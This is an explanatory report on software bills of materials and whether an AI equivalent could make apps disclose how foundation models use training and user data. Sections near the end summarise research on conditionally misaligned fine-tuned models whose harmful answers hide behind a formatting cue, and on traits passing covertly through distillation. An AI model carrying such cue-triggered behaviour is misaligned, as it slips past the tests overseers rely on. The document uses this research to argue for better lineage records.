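# Software bills of materials for AI models: can an upstream disclosure standard make apps report how foundation models use data?

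## What is a software bill of materials, and how does an app come to depend on someone else's model?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. The name comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts that go into a product such as a car. The closest thing to an official definition is in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 other agencies, including ones from Australia and Slovakia. They describe an SBOM as a nested inventory, like the ingredients list on a packet of food. If a component contains other components, the SBOM should list those too.

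A component is any unit of software that someone can identify and track on its own. It is first-party if it comes from the company that writes the bill and third-party if it comes from outside. Third-party components usually bring in further components. If an app uses library A, and library A uses library B, then B is a transitive dependency of the app. The app relies on B even though nobody at the company that makes the app chose it.

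Suppose an app written in Python uses OpenAI's chat models. Its programmers install one library, openai, which depends on another, HTTPX2, to handle web requests (OpenAI, 2026). According to Pydantic's *HTTPX2* page, HTTPX2 depends on httpcore2, which in turn depends on h11.

```
the app
└── openai 3.41.0          talks to OpenAI's models
    └── httpx2 2.16.0      sends web requests
        └── httpcore2      manages the connections
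            └── h11        reads and writes the HTTP/1.1 protocol
```

The programmers picked the first of these four libraries and got the others along with it. That matters when something goes wrong at the bottom. In April 2025 researchers disclosed that versions of h11 before 0.16.0 were too lenient about line endings in messages that arrive in chunks, which could let an attacker smuggle in a hidden web request. OSV's *h11 accepts some malformed Chunked-Encoding bodies* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, rates the problem 9.1 out of 10, though an attack also needs a buggy proxy server in front of the buggy library. A team that has never heard of h11 can't easily tell whether any of this concerns it. A team with an SBOM searches the file for "h11" and looks at the version number. (The Log4j flaw of December 2021 posed the same problem on a vastly larger scale.)

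Transitive dependencies can also disappear. Simon Willison maintains llm, a widely used command-line tool for language models. The tool used an older web library, httpx, without declaring it as a dependency, because the openai library had always installed it. Security Arsenal (2026), a security firm, recounts that new installations of llm stopped working in August 2026, when version 3 of openai dropped httpx. There was no break-in or data leak. Willison (2026) moved the tool to HTTPX2 in *llm 0.33*.

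### What a bill of materials records

The official guidance sets out "minimum elements", the fields and practices that every SBOM should contain. There are 17 data fields. Nine describe the bill itself, such as who wrote it, when, and with what tool. The other eight describe each component, and for HTTPX2 an entry might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for HTTPX2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The name its producer gave it | HTTPX2 |
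| Version | The producer's label for this release | 2.16.0 |
| Producer | Who created the component | Pydantic |
| Identifiers | Keys for looking it up in databases | pkg:pypi/httpx2@2.16.0 |
| Hash value | A fingerprint of the file | fd2c5d79…0308d49a |
| Hash algorithm | The method that computed the fingerprint | SHA-256 |
| Licence | The terms of use | BSD |
| Dependency relationship | What it belongs to and what it needs | Part of openai; needs httpcore2 |

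The hash is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so a recipient can check that the file on its own servers is the one in the list.

The producer of a component and the author of the bill are often different parties. An app maker writing an SBOM has to fill in these fields for h11, which it didn't write. That's manageable with open-source code, because the file, the licence and the version number are public. It's harder when the component belongs to a company that publishes little about it.

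An earlier US document from 2021 called for an SBOM to list only top-level dependencies because, as CISA explains, the tools of the time could do no better. The 2026 guidance calls for all components, including transitive ones. It sets no minimum number of levels, but the list should be complete enough that someone who reads about a new flaw in a library, and doesn't find that library in the SBOM, can conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them. SBOM authors may leave out files that aren't code, though they may include ones that matter for security, such as configuration files. This exemption is harmless for an icon or a font, but much less obviously so for a file of model weights.

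Any real bill will have missing values. The 2021 document called them all "known unknowns", a term that organisations complained was ambiguous. CISA and its partners now ask the bill's author to say whether missing information is unknown, because the author doesn't have it, or withheld, because the author has it but won't include it. A recipient who sees "unknown" for a component's licence learns that the app maker hasn't established the terms, and can ask the component's producer. If the entry is "withheld", the recipient can ask the author, who should have a process for questions about redacted security information. Recipients may also treat a bill as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component. The agencies state explicitly that this guidance creates no new legal requirements.

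Most SBOMs use one of two file formats. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962. CycloneDX began at the software-security non-profit OWASP, and the industry body Ecma International publishes it as the standard ECMA-424.

### Three ways to depend on a model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that many products then adapt or call. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. The model consists of these weights and an architecture, which is the plan of calculation that uses them. Running the model requires the weights and enough computing power, so anyone without both has to send their text to someone who has them.

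When one company's product relies on another company's model, the model is upstream and the product is a downstream app. An app can come to rely on an upstream model in three ways.

*Calling a hosted model.* The app sends text over the network, through an interface called an API, to a company that runs the model on its own machines. In OpenAI's sample code, the programmer writes the model's name, "gpt-5.5", next to the text it should process, and the library sends both. The model's weights stay with the company. The tree of libraries above lists four pieces of code that the app needs to reach the model, but not the model itself. The only trace of the model in the app is its name in a line of code, which a programmer can change in a few seconds.

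The guidance is unclear on whether a hosted model belongs in an ordinary SBOM. CISA defines a dependency as a relationship where "one component is necessary for the operation of the other", and a chatbot can't operate without its model. The agencies also count AI systems and online services among possible components. But they describe the dependency field as recording that one component *includes* another, and nothing the app maker ships includes a hosted model. An SBOM author who listed the model anyway would have to mark its hash "unknown", because they never see the file.

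*Shipping downloaded weights.* Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights others can download, run and modify. An app maker can put the weights file in its product or on its own servers. The model is then much more like an ordinary software library, because it is a file with a hash, a version and a licence, but the file doesn't list the data used to train the model.

An app maker can also ship weights derived from another model. One way is fine-tuning, which means training an open-weight model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. This changes the weights and therefore the hash, and the app maker may well rename the model too. A reader who sees only the new name and hash cannot tell which model it came from, or that it inherited whatever the older model learned. A related step, distillation, trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, so the new file may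 contain none of the old weights. The record of such steps is the model's lineage. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) includes lineage in its voluntary "SBOM for AI", which adds AI fields to the ordinary ones. Others call this an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM.

Commercial products mix these freely. Zoom's *Models processing storage and usage* lists Zoom-hosted models and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behind the AI features of its meeting software. Perplexity supplies some web search results, and ElevenLabs serves other features. In December 2025, Zoom added that its users could also draw on open models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron (Zoom, 2025). Zoom's system picks a model for each task, so even with a complete list of the models Zoom might use, a participant couldn't tell which of them handled a particular meeting.

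### Two senses of data use

People who ask how a model "uses data" can mean two quite different things.

One is training data, the material that a developer gathered or generated to make the model. Rights holders want to know whether it includes their books, photographs or articles, and the answer can decide a lawsuit. In September 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed claims over ten of Google's AI models because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their copyrighted works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Three authors who sued Nvidia named a model, Megatron 345M, and plausibly alleged that Nvidia had trained it on a dataset that included their books, so their claim went ahead in May 2026. The judge in that case also refused to dismiss allegations about "unidentified models", as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia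 Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports, so a claim can sometimes proceed without naming the model. People whose posts, faces or medical details a developer may have collected from the web are mostly concerned about privacy, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

The other sense is user input data, which is whatever an app's users type, say or upload. The upstream company may log this data, keep it or train on it. This matters to users and to business customers, who may owe their own clients confidentiality. Zoom's *AI Companion Security and Privacy* explains that data from its AI assistant goes to Zoom-hosted models, third-party models or both, and names Anthropic and OpenAI among its subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data on Zoom's behalf.

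A developer fixes a model's training data before release, so it is the same for everyone who uses that model. The handling of user input can depend on the contract, the account settings and the country, and it can change even when the model doesn't. A list of components can include facts about a model's training data just as it includes a library's licence. It's less clear where the list would include the handling of user input, which is a fact about a service and its terms.

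The two senses overlap when a company trains on what its users give it. Companies have an obvious motive to do so, because the easiest data to obtain is whatever already flows through the product, such as customer calls and meeting transcripts (the law firm ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*, 2026). That lawsuit concerns Otter.ai, a transcription service. A plaintiff sued it in August 2025, alleging that by default the service neither asks the people in a meeting for permission to record nor alerts them that Otter receives the recordings to improve its AI (Michigan Public, 2025). Otter's defence is that it only acts on the instructions of whoever holds the account or hosts the meeting, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*. In August 2026 the judge dismissed some claims, including one of unauthorised computer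 access, and let others proceed, including claims over real-time interception and the collection of biometric voice data (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). That ruling doesn't establish that Otter did what the plaintiffs allege. A second notes app, Granola, also faces a class action. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks Granola's position on giving notice is weaker, because Otter at least sends a visible bot into the meeting (*What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*).

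### A meeting-notes app and its user's questions

The running example here is an invented app that records and transcribes meetings. When a user asks a question about a meeting, such as "what did we agree on the budget?", the app sends the transcript to a hosted chat model run by another company. The app also includes a small summariser that runs on the user's laptop and writes a short recap when the meeting ends. The app maker produced the summariser by fine-tuning an open-weight model published by a third company. The app therefore depends on two upstream developers, and the user has no contract with either.

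Suppose this user works at a law firm, reads the news about Otter, and sits down to write to the app maker. The letter might ask:

- Which company's model receives my transcripts, and does that company pass them on to anyone else?
- How long does it keep them, and can its staff read them?
- Does it train on them? Do you?
- What data did the chat model's developer train it on?
- Which model did you build the summariser from, and what was in *its* training data?
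- What did you fine-tune the summariser on? Was it other customers' meetings?
- If you switch to a different model next month, how will I find out?

The first three questions and the last are at least partly about user input data, and the others are about training data, although the sixth could be about both. An ordinary SBOM for the app would list software packages such as h11, but it wouldn't reliably answer any of these questions.

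The app maker knows some of the answers, such as what it used for fine-tuning. It depends on the chat model's developer for whatever that company chooses or has to disclose about its training data, and on the third company for whatever it wrote down about the summariser's parent model at the time. Suppliers already pass component lists for code down chains like this one. The question is whether a disclosure standard for upstream developers can similarly make apps report how the foundation models they rely on use data, including both training data and the data users put in.

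## How well has the bill of materials worked for open-source libraries?

People who argue for bills of materials usually cite the Log4j emergency of December 2021. Log4j is a free Java library that writes logs, the running records a program keeps of what it does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and programmers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 the project accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j fetch data from other servers while writing a log entry. An attacker could exploit this feature by getting the right line of text into a log, perhaps just by typing it into a login form. Log4j would then fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

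According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately on November 24. By December 9 people were discussing it on the Chinese platform WeChat, and Apache rushed out a fix the next day. The US government's vulnerability database gave the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

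Apache released a fix for the Log4j flaw almost at once, but the hard part was finding out where to apply it. Anyone can download Apache's libraries, so Apache had no list of users to warn. Log4j was also often inside a component of another component, where common scanning methods missed it. Organisations that had bought their software had to wait for each vendor to search its own products. CISA and outside volunteers compiled a public list of affected products during the emergency. Meanwhile, researchers kept finding more flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three further upgrades before the end of the month, which meant many teams had to patch their software again.

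One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. That figure covers the whole response, including patching, so it's an upper limit on the hours a component list could have saved the department. As of July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but many organisations told it that the response had disrupted their business and delayed other work, including repairs to other flaws.

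### Looking up a flaw

With SBOMs, the search should work roughly as follows. An organisation collects a bill for each product it runs and keeps them together. When someone discloses a flaw, a public database publishes an entry listing the library and the affected versions. A scanner then compares that entry with every component in every bill. For Log4j, it would look for versions of log4j-core, the library's main package, below 2.15.0 and return the products that contain them. The comparison takes very little time and doesn't require contacting vendors.

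CISA maintains that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster than those without, though it gives no figure. The Log4j incident doesn't support this claim. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find Log4j. The Board attributed this to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of software that could read the lists automatically. The first official US guidance on what an SBOM should contain was only five months old at the time, so the incident is weak evidence of how well SBOMs work, though it did strengthen the case for having them.

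A match in a lookup means that a product contains a flawed version of a library, but an attacker may not be able to exploit the flaw, because the product may never run the faulty code. The producer can tell its customers this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a short machine-readable notice. It names a product and a flaw and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. For example, the flaw in h11 is only exploitable behind a buggy proxy server. If the maker of the meeting-notes app checked its proxies and found no such bug, it could publish a "not affected" statement, and a customer's scanner could then dismiss the alert.

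Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, object that VEX is only a format for reporting a conclusion. Somebody still has to work out whether the flaw matters, and VEX moves that job from the customer to the producer. The producer is better placed to do it because it has the source code, but it also has an interest in answering "not affected".

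### From guidance to law

Work on a standard list began before the Log4j vulnerability was disclosed. From 2018 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought software makers and buyers together to agree on what the list should contain. In May 2021 President Biden's Executive Order 14028 made SBOMs part of federal security policy and required the department to publish their minimum elements. NTIA published them that July, including seven data fields.

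CISA later took over the work. It published a draft revision in August 2025 and, with its partner agencies, the final version on July 29, 2026. The revision extends the list to transitive dependencies and adds ten fields, including the hash, the licence and a digital signature by the bill's author. Another new field records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build, which turns source code into a program that can run. CISA also renamed NTIA's "supplier" field "producer" because it found the old term ambiguous, particularly for companies that only distribute software.

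The guidance is voluntary, but some laws do require SBOMs:

| Rules | Who must produce an SBOM | Who gets to see it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which covers most connected hardware and software | Market surveillance authorities, on a reasoned request; customers only if the manufacturer chooses | Applies in full from December 11, 2027 |
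| US medical-device law | Companies seeking to market devices that can connect to the internet | The Food and Drug Administration | Since March 2023 |
| US federal procurement | Only vendors whose contracts require it | The agency that asked | Left to each agency since January 2026 |

The European law is the broadest of these, but it lets manufacturers keep the SBOM private, in the technical documentation they hold to show that they comply. The Act requires the SBOM to cover top-level dependencies "at the very least", so a bill for the Python app described earlier could list the openai library and stop there, three levels above h11. This standard is lower than the 2026 guidance and would have worked poorly for Log4j.

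US procurement policy has become looser. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, rescinded a 2022 policy that in his view had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Federal agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and develop assurance policies that match their own risks. They may, but need not, write contracts that require a producer to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, they should request an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", meaning the software running on the provider's machines.

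OMB's rescission of the 2022 policy is a smaller change for SBOMs than it sounds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the policy had not strictly required agencies to obtain them. The US government now recommends SBOMs through CISA but does not require its own agencies to ask for them.

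### Do the tools find the right components?

Almost all SBOMs are produced by tools that scan the software. The 2021 guidance asked recipients to make allowances for mistakes. CISA has now removed that clause, saying that better technology means recipients can expect accurate data, but researchers who have tested the tools are much less confident.

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six tools on 3,287 GitHub projects, measuring how far each pair of tools agreed on the packages in a project. Average agreement was 8% for C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python. Agreement was no better when the researchers repeated the test a year later, in October 2025, with newer versions of the tools. New versions agreed with their predecessors on only about half of the packages.

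These averages make the tools look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list, so a tool that lists ten direct dependencies scores 10% against one that lists the same ten plus 90 transitive ones, although neither has made an error. One of the six tools, ScanCode, found no dependencies in a separate accuracy check, which lowers the score of every pair that includes it. The best pair reached 64%, on Java. Still, a customer who receives an SBOM can't see what another tool would have listed, which is a good reason for the 2026 guidance to call for the tool's name and version.

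To check the tools' accuracy, Wang and colleagues identified by hand the 660 packages that 100 Python projects depend on. GitHub's tool found 58.5% of them on average, but produced usable output for only 36 of the projects. The next best, cdxgen, found 43% across 98 projects, and the popular tool Syft found 12% across all 100. Every tool got the licence right less than a fifth of the time. Some of the inaccuracy comes from the projects rather than the tools, since nearly three quarters of the packages had no explicit version number anywhere in the project for a tool to report.

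Zhou and colleagues got a different result by changing what the tools read. Programmers usually list their direct dependencies in a project file, which often gives only a range of acceptable versions. Some package managers, the programs that download and install libraries, also write a lock file that records the exact version of everything they installed, including transitive dependencies. When Syft and a second tool, Trivy, read lock files from projects in four languages, they produced identical lists every time, and those lists exactly matched the lock files across more than 270,000 dependencies.

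That perfect score is partly circular, because the tools read the same lock file they were graded against. It does show that the tools can copy a good record, but not that the record includes everything in the finished product. The score also covers only names and versions, since lock files of this kind don't supply licences or producers.

Many projects also have no lock file. Of the 2,414 in this study, 741 did, and the researchers tried to generate one for each of the others:

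| Language | Projects | Already had a lock file | Success rate for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 1,033 | 481 | 96.4% |
| Ruby | 757 | 159 | 76.3% |
| PHP | 381 | 78 | 54.5% |
| Python | 243 | 23 | 19.1% |

Rust has one official package manager that nearly everybody uses, while Python has several that don't work well together. The Python figure would probably have been higher if the researchers had tried more than one package manager. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar split between languages. Syft covered 100% of dependencies in Rust projects but only 44% in JavaScript ones, and Trivy covered 84% and 33%. Without a lock file, both tools produced an empty SBOM.

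An empty or incomplete SBOM can mislead its recipient. Under the 2026 guidance, recipients should be able to conclude from a library's absence that the software doesn't contain it. If the tool missed the library without reporting the gap, that conclusion is false, and the recipient has less reason to keep looking than if there had been no SBOM.

Manually installed software is especially easy to miss. It often appears in container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, a public library of such images. About half contained at least one manually installed package, and well-known SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations.

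*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically for 10,000 popular projects, a thousand in each of ten languages. None fully met the basic seven-field standard of 2021, because GitHub's tool leaves out the supplier's name. That omission doesn't matter much for finding vulnerabilities. In nearly every language, GitHub's SBOMs could be matched to more known vulnerabilities than those from Syft, Trivy or Microsoft's tool, because they had more components with usable identifiers.

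### False alarms

Even when an SBOM is accurate, most of the vulnerabilities that scanners report from it can be false alarms. Zhou and colleagues ran two vulnerability scanners on the accurate SBOMs they had made from lock files, then picked 16 projects to check by hand. The scanners reported 113 vulnerabilities in these projects. The researchers could confirm nine, a false-alarm rate of 92%, and 12 of the 16 projects had no confirmed vulnerability. In most of the false alarms, the SBOM correctly listed a flawed version of a library, but the project's own code never called the faulty function.

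Sixteen projects is a small sample, so the 92% is a rough guide at best, but other research has found similar problems. In one comparison that *Software Dark Matter* cites, nine tools run on the same application reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research literature, counts false alarms among the main barriers to using SBOMs, because security teams must sort through them by hand and come to distrust the results.

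Zhou and colleagues could discard 62% of the false alarms by tracing which functions each project actually calls. This is hard to automate for every flaw because the main public databases often don't record which function is at fault. A VEX statement could supply the same information, but only if the producer has done the analysis.

### Who publishes and uses them

Adoption figures depend heavily on what is measured. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were "implementing or planning" an SBOM strategy. That phrase covers both companies that check SBOMs every day and companies that have only started planning to use them. Public SBOMs are scarce. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) mentions an earlier search of the site that found only 186 projects providing one. Neither number is much evidence of how often vendors give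 SBOMs to customers privately, or of whether customers use them.

### Five conditions behind the successes

An SBOM for ordinary code says nothing about training data or about what happens to user input data. What might carry over to AI is the set of conditions that make these lists useful, though whether models can meet them is a separate question. For open-source libraries there are five:

1. *Components have a stable identity.* Everyone who uses version 2.14.1 of log4j-core has the same code and can call it by the same name. Matching breaks down without this. For one pair of tools on C and C++ projects, Wang and colleagues measured 76% agreement when the same package name was enough to count as a match. This fell to 3% when the version or identifier also had to correspond.

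2. *A tool can generate the list from files that the build already uses.* A lock file exists because programmers want their software to install the same way twice, and the SBOM is a by-product. Nobody has to remember what they used or decide what to admit to. The manually installed packages in container images are what happens when the component never passes through such a file.

3. *There is a shared record of flaws.* The two scanners that Zhou and colleagues tested draw on different databases, yet they reported 5,615 and 5,555 vulnerabilities across the whole collection. They can agree this closely because flaws have common reference numbers and each entry gives the affected versions. A component name on its own would tell the customer nothing about risk.

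4. *A fix is available.* Someone who found Log4j on December 10 could upgrade it. Where a vendor had not yet updated its product, customers had to block suspicious traffic, delete the faulty file themselves or disconnect the machine. Finding a component is worth much less if the only remedy is to stop using the product.

5. *A buyer or regulator asks for the list and reads it.* A vendor gains little from volunteering a list of its own weak points. The Food and Drug Administration can make an SBOM a condition of selling a device, and a large customer can make it a condition of a contract. European customers will have to rely on the authorities or the manufacturer's goodwill, and US agencies now decide for themselves whether to ask.

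## How do model weights differ from code as a component?

The meeting-notes app contains h11, a small library whose code anyone can read, and the summariser, a file of several billion numbers. SBOMs work for libraries like h11 because each library has a stable name, tools can list it automatically, public databases record its flaws, and users can usually install a version that fixes them. Weights do worse on all four counts. Whether anybody asks for an SBOM depends more on buyers and regulators than on the component. Here, "data" nearly always means training data, because weights don't reveal how a company handles user input unless the company trained on it.

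Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues note in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) that the AI parts are typically a small fraction of the whole system. The rest still belongs in an ordinary SBOM, including the library that loads the summariser and the database that stores the meetings. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for a US think tank, want every AIBOM to include a full SBOM or come with one.

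An SBOM can also include a model's configuration files. These may set the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. A new system prompt can greatly change the model's behaviour without changing the weights or their hash. The 2026 US guidance makes configuration files optional.

Downloaded weights are a file, so an app maker can record their hash and version and check the developer's signature. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers sign the weights, the datasets and the training code, and link them in one record. A signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the developer described the training data honestly.

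### Which model is it?

A hash identifies one exact file, but the same model often circulates as many different files. The usual reason is quantisation, which rounds the weights to save space. A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on most laptops. The quantised model usually gives similar answers, but its file has a completely different hash. Light fine-tuning also changes the hash completely.

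Suppose researchers find a fault in the summariser's parent model and publish that model's hash. A customer who searches the app's SBOM for the hash will find nothing, although the summariser may well have the same fault. The problem is milder for compiled code. Two compilers can turn the same source into different files, but a library's name and version are usually enough to identify it. Friedman and Leiserson warn against relying on a model's name alone, because names aren't unique and organisations reuse and abbreviate them.

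An app maker who uses a hosted model has only the model's name. In spring 2025, developers could call a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name ending in "03-25", for March 25. On May 6 Google released a new version, "05-06". Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the old name now pointed to the new model and that developers didn't need to do anything. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posted a request for the March model and the response, which came from the May model. Google later redirected the May name as well, according to a reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*

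Google did announce the first change, and the response included the actual version, so a careful app maker could have logged it. But an AIBOM that listed the March model would have become wrong in May without any change to the app. This can't happen with h11 0.16.0, because the public repository of Python packages doesn't let anyone replace a file once it's published.

Providers make other changes without announcing them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on 189 hosted models from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers asked each model for a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. When they asked two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, neither would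 share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

These detections are statistical, and some may reflect new hardware or software running the same weights. Still, 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. One possible cause is that a provider has switched to a quantised copy to save money without telling customers, a concern that *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) raises. Even when the original weights are public and have a hash, a customer can't assume that the provider is running those exact weights.

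Most methods for identifying a hosted model check whether it has been swapped for another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats drift under a single label as a separate problem. For example, the model that OpenAI serves as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 could have a different configuration today than it had last month, even if the provider sincerely regards it as the same model.

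### What did it learn from?

A scanner can often find a library inside a compiled program even if the documentation doesn't mention it. Safronov and colleagues describe how such tools look for leftover metadata and identifying strings of text. Nothing similar works for training data. Each training example slightly adjusts a very large number of weights, and later examples adjust the same weights again, so no part of the weights file corresponds to a particular book or website.

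A model's weights are also too small to store all of its training text, so training has to discard most of the exact wording. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The smallest version has 8 billion weights and takes up 16 gigabytes, less than a three-thousandth the size of that text.

Some training text does survive in the weights, though. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised a few books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, but that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, the passage was very likely in its training data. The match doesn't identify the dataset, since the developer could have collected the passage from a book archive, a fan site or another model's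 output.

Failing to extract something from a model is much weaker evidence about the training data than succeeding. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and generated 500 pictures from each caption. Their automatic test found near-copies of 94 of the training images, less than 0.1%, even though the researchers had picked the ones most likely to come out. They could recognise the copies only because the list of training images was public.

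Another approach is membership inference, in which a tester checks whether the model predicts a text they already have unusually well. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several such tests on language models with public training data, so they could check the results. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. A model may predict a text easily because it trained on that text or on a lot of similar text. A law firm that suspects the summariser was fine-tuned on its meetings has somewhat better odds of detecting it, because developers often train on a small fine-tuning set several times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Even then, a negative result wouldn't prove that the app maker hadn't used the meetings.

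The developer's training program, by contrast, had to read the data from somewhere, so its settings and logs can serve as a kind of lock file. Safronov and colleagues' design would hash the datasets when the program reads them. A list of training data can therefore be generated automatically, but only by the developer, and Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest developers treat both data and lineage as trade secrets.

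### What does a derived model inherit?

An app that uses a derived model depends on the older model too, but what it inherits varies with the kind of derivation.

*Fine-tuning* preserves whatever the parent model learned unless the new training overwrites it, and some of what remains can be hard to notice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned it again on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations, and the harmful answers almost disappeared from standard tests. But when they asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the original training, 0.41% were harmful, about ten times the rate without this cue. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

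A rate of 0.41% is low, though two of the eight test questions stood out. The later training had clearly removed most of the harmful behavior. More of it remained hidden when the team mixed the two kinds of data instead of using one after the other. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time with the cue and less than 0.4% without it. An app maker who fine-tunes a parent model on meeting notes and then runs standard tests could easily miss this behavior. Knowing the parent's lineage would at least tell them which cues to try.

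*Adapters* are small add-ons that leave the parent's weights alone. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices, and LoRA adds a correction to a matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as W₀. The rank, r, is the width of B and limits how complicated the correction can be. The developer picks α to set the correction's strength. A W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536. The adapter is useless without its parent, so an app that ships them separately has two components to list and inherits everything in the parent. A developer can also add the correction to W₀ once and save the result, in which case the app ships a single file that doesn't show an adapter was ever used.

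*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, for example by averaging each pair of corresponding numbers. It's hard to predict which traits the merged model will take from each parent. Friedman and Leiserson say that lineage may be difficult to document precisely after merging or extensive retraining.

In *distillation*, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the student can pick up more than those outputs show, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student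 questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one run of the experiment, the student, a Qwen model from Alibaba, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and in 50.4% afterward. A scan of the training data for the word "wolf" would have found nothing.

The effect is fragile. The 50.4% figure was for an adapter of rank 32, and at rank 2 it fell to 1%. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training, and they couldn't produce it at all with Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must start from the same base model. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a common hazard, but it is a reason to record which model wrote the training data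 and whether that model shares an ancestor with the student.

Models can also inherit habits in a more ordinary way, which may matter more. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reported that Gemini models often produce text doubting that the year is really 2026. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash, starting from its state before any fine-tuning, on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model. It acquired the habit when a larger Gemini model wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo. This isn't subliminal learning in the strict sense, because the two Gemini models have different starting weights.

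The team then tried to remove the habit by deleting the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, but this had almost no effect. Replacing the Gemini answers to the same prompts with Olmo's did remove it. The results are preliminary and concern one family of models, but they suggest that which teacher model is used can matter more than whether any particular example is included. Olmo's answers came from two other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and a lineage record that covered only inherited weights would omit both.

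### Can a database list bad datasets?

The public entry for h11 can list every version before 0.16.0 as flawed. A similar entry for a dataset would be less reliable, because a dataset's effect on a model can depend on what else the model trained on.

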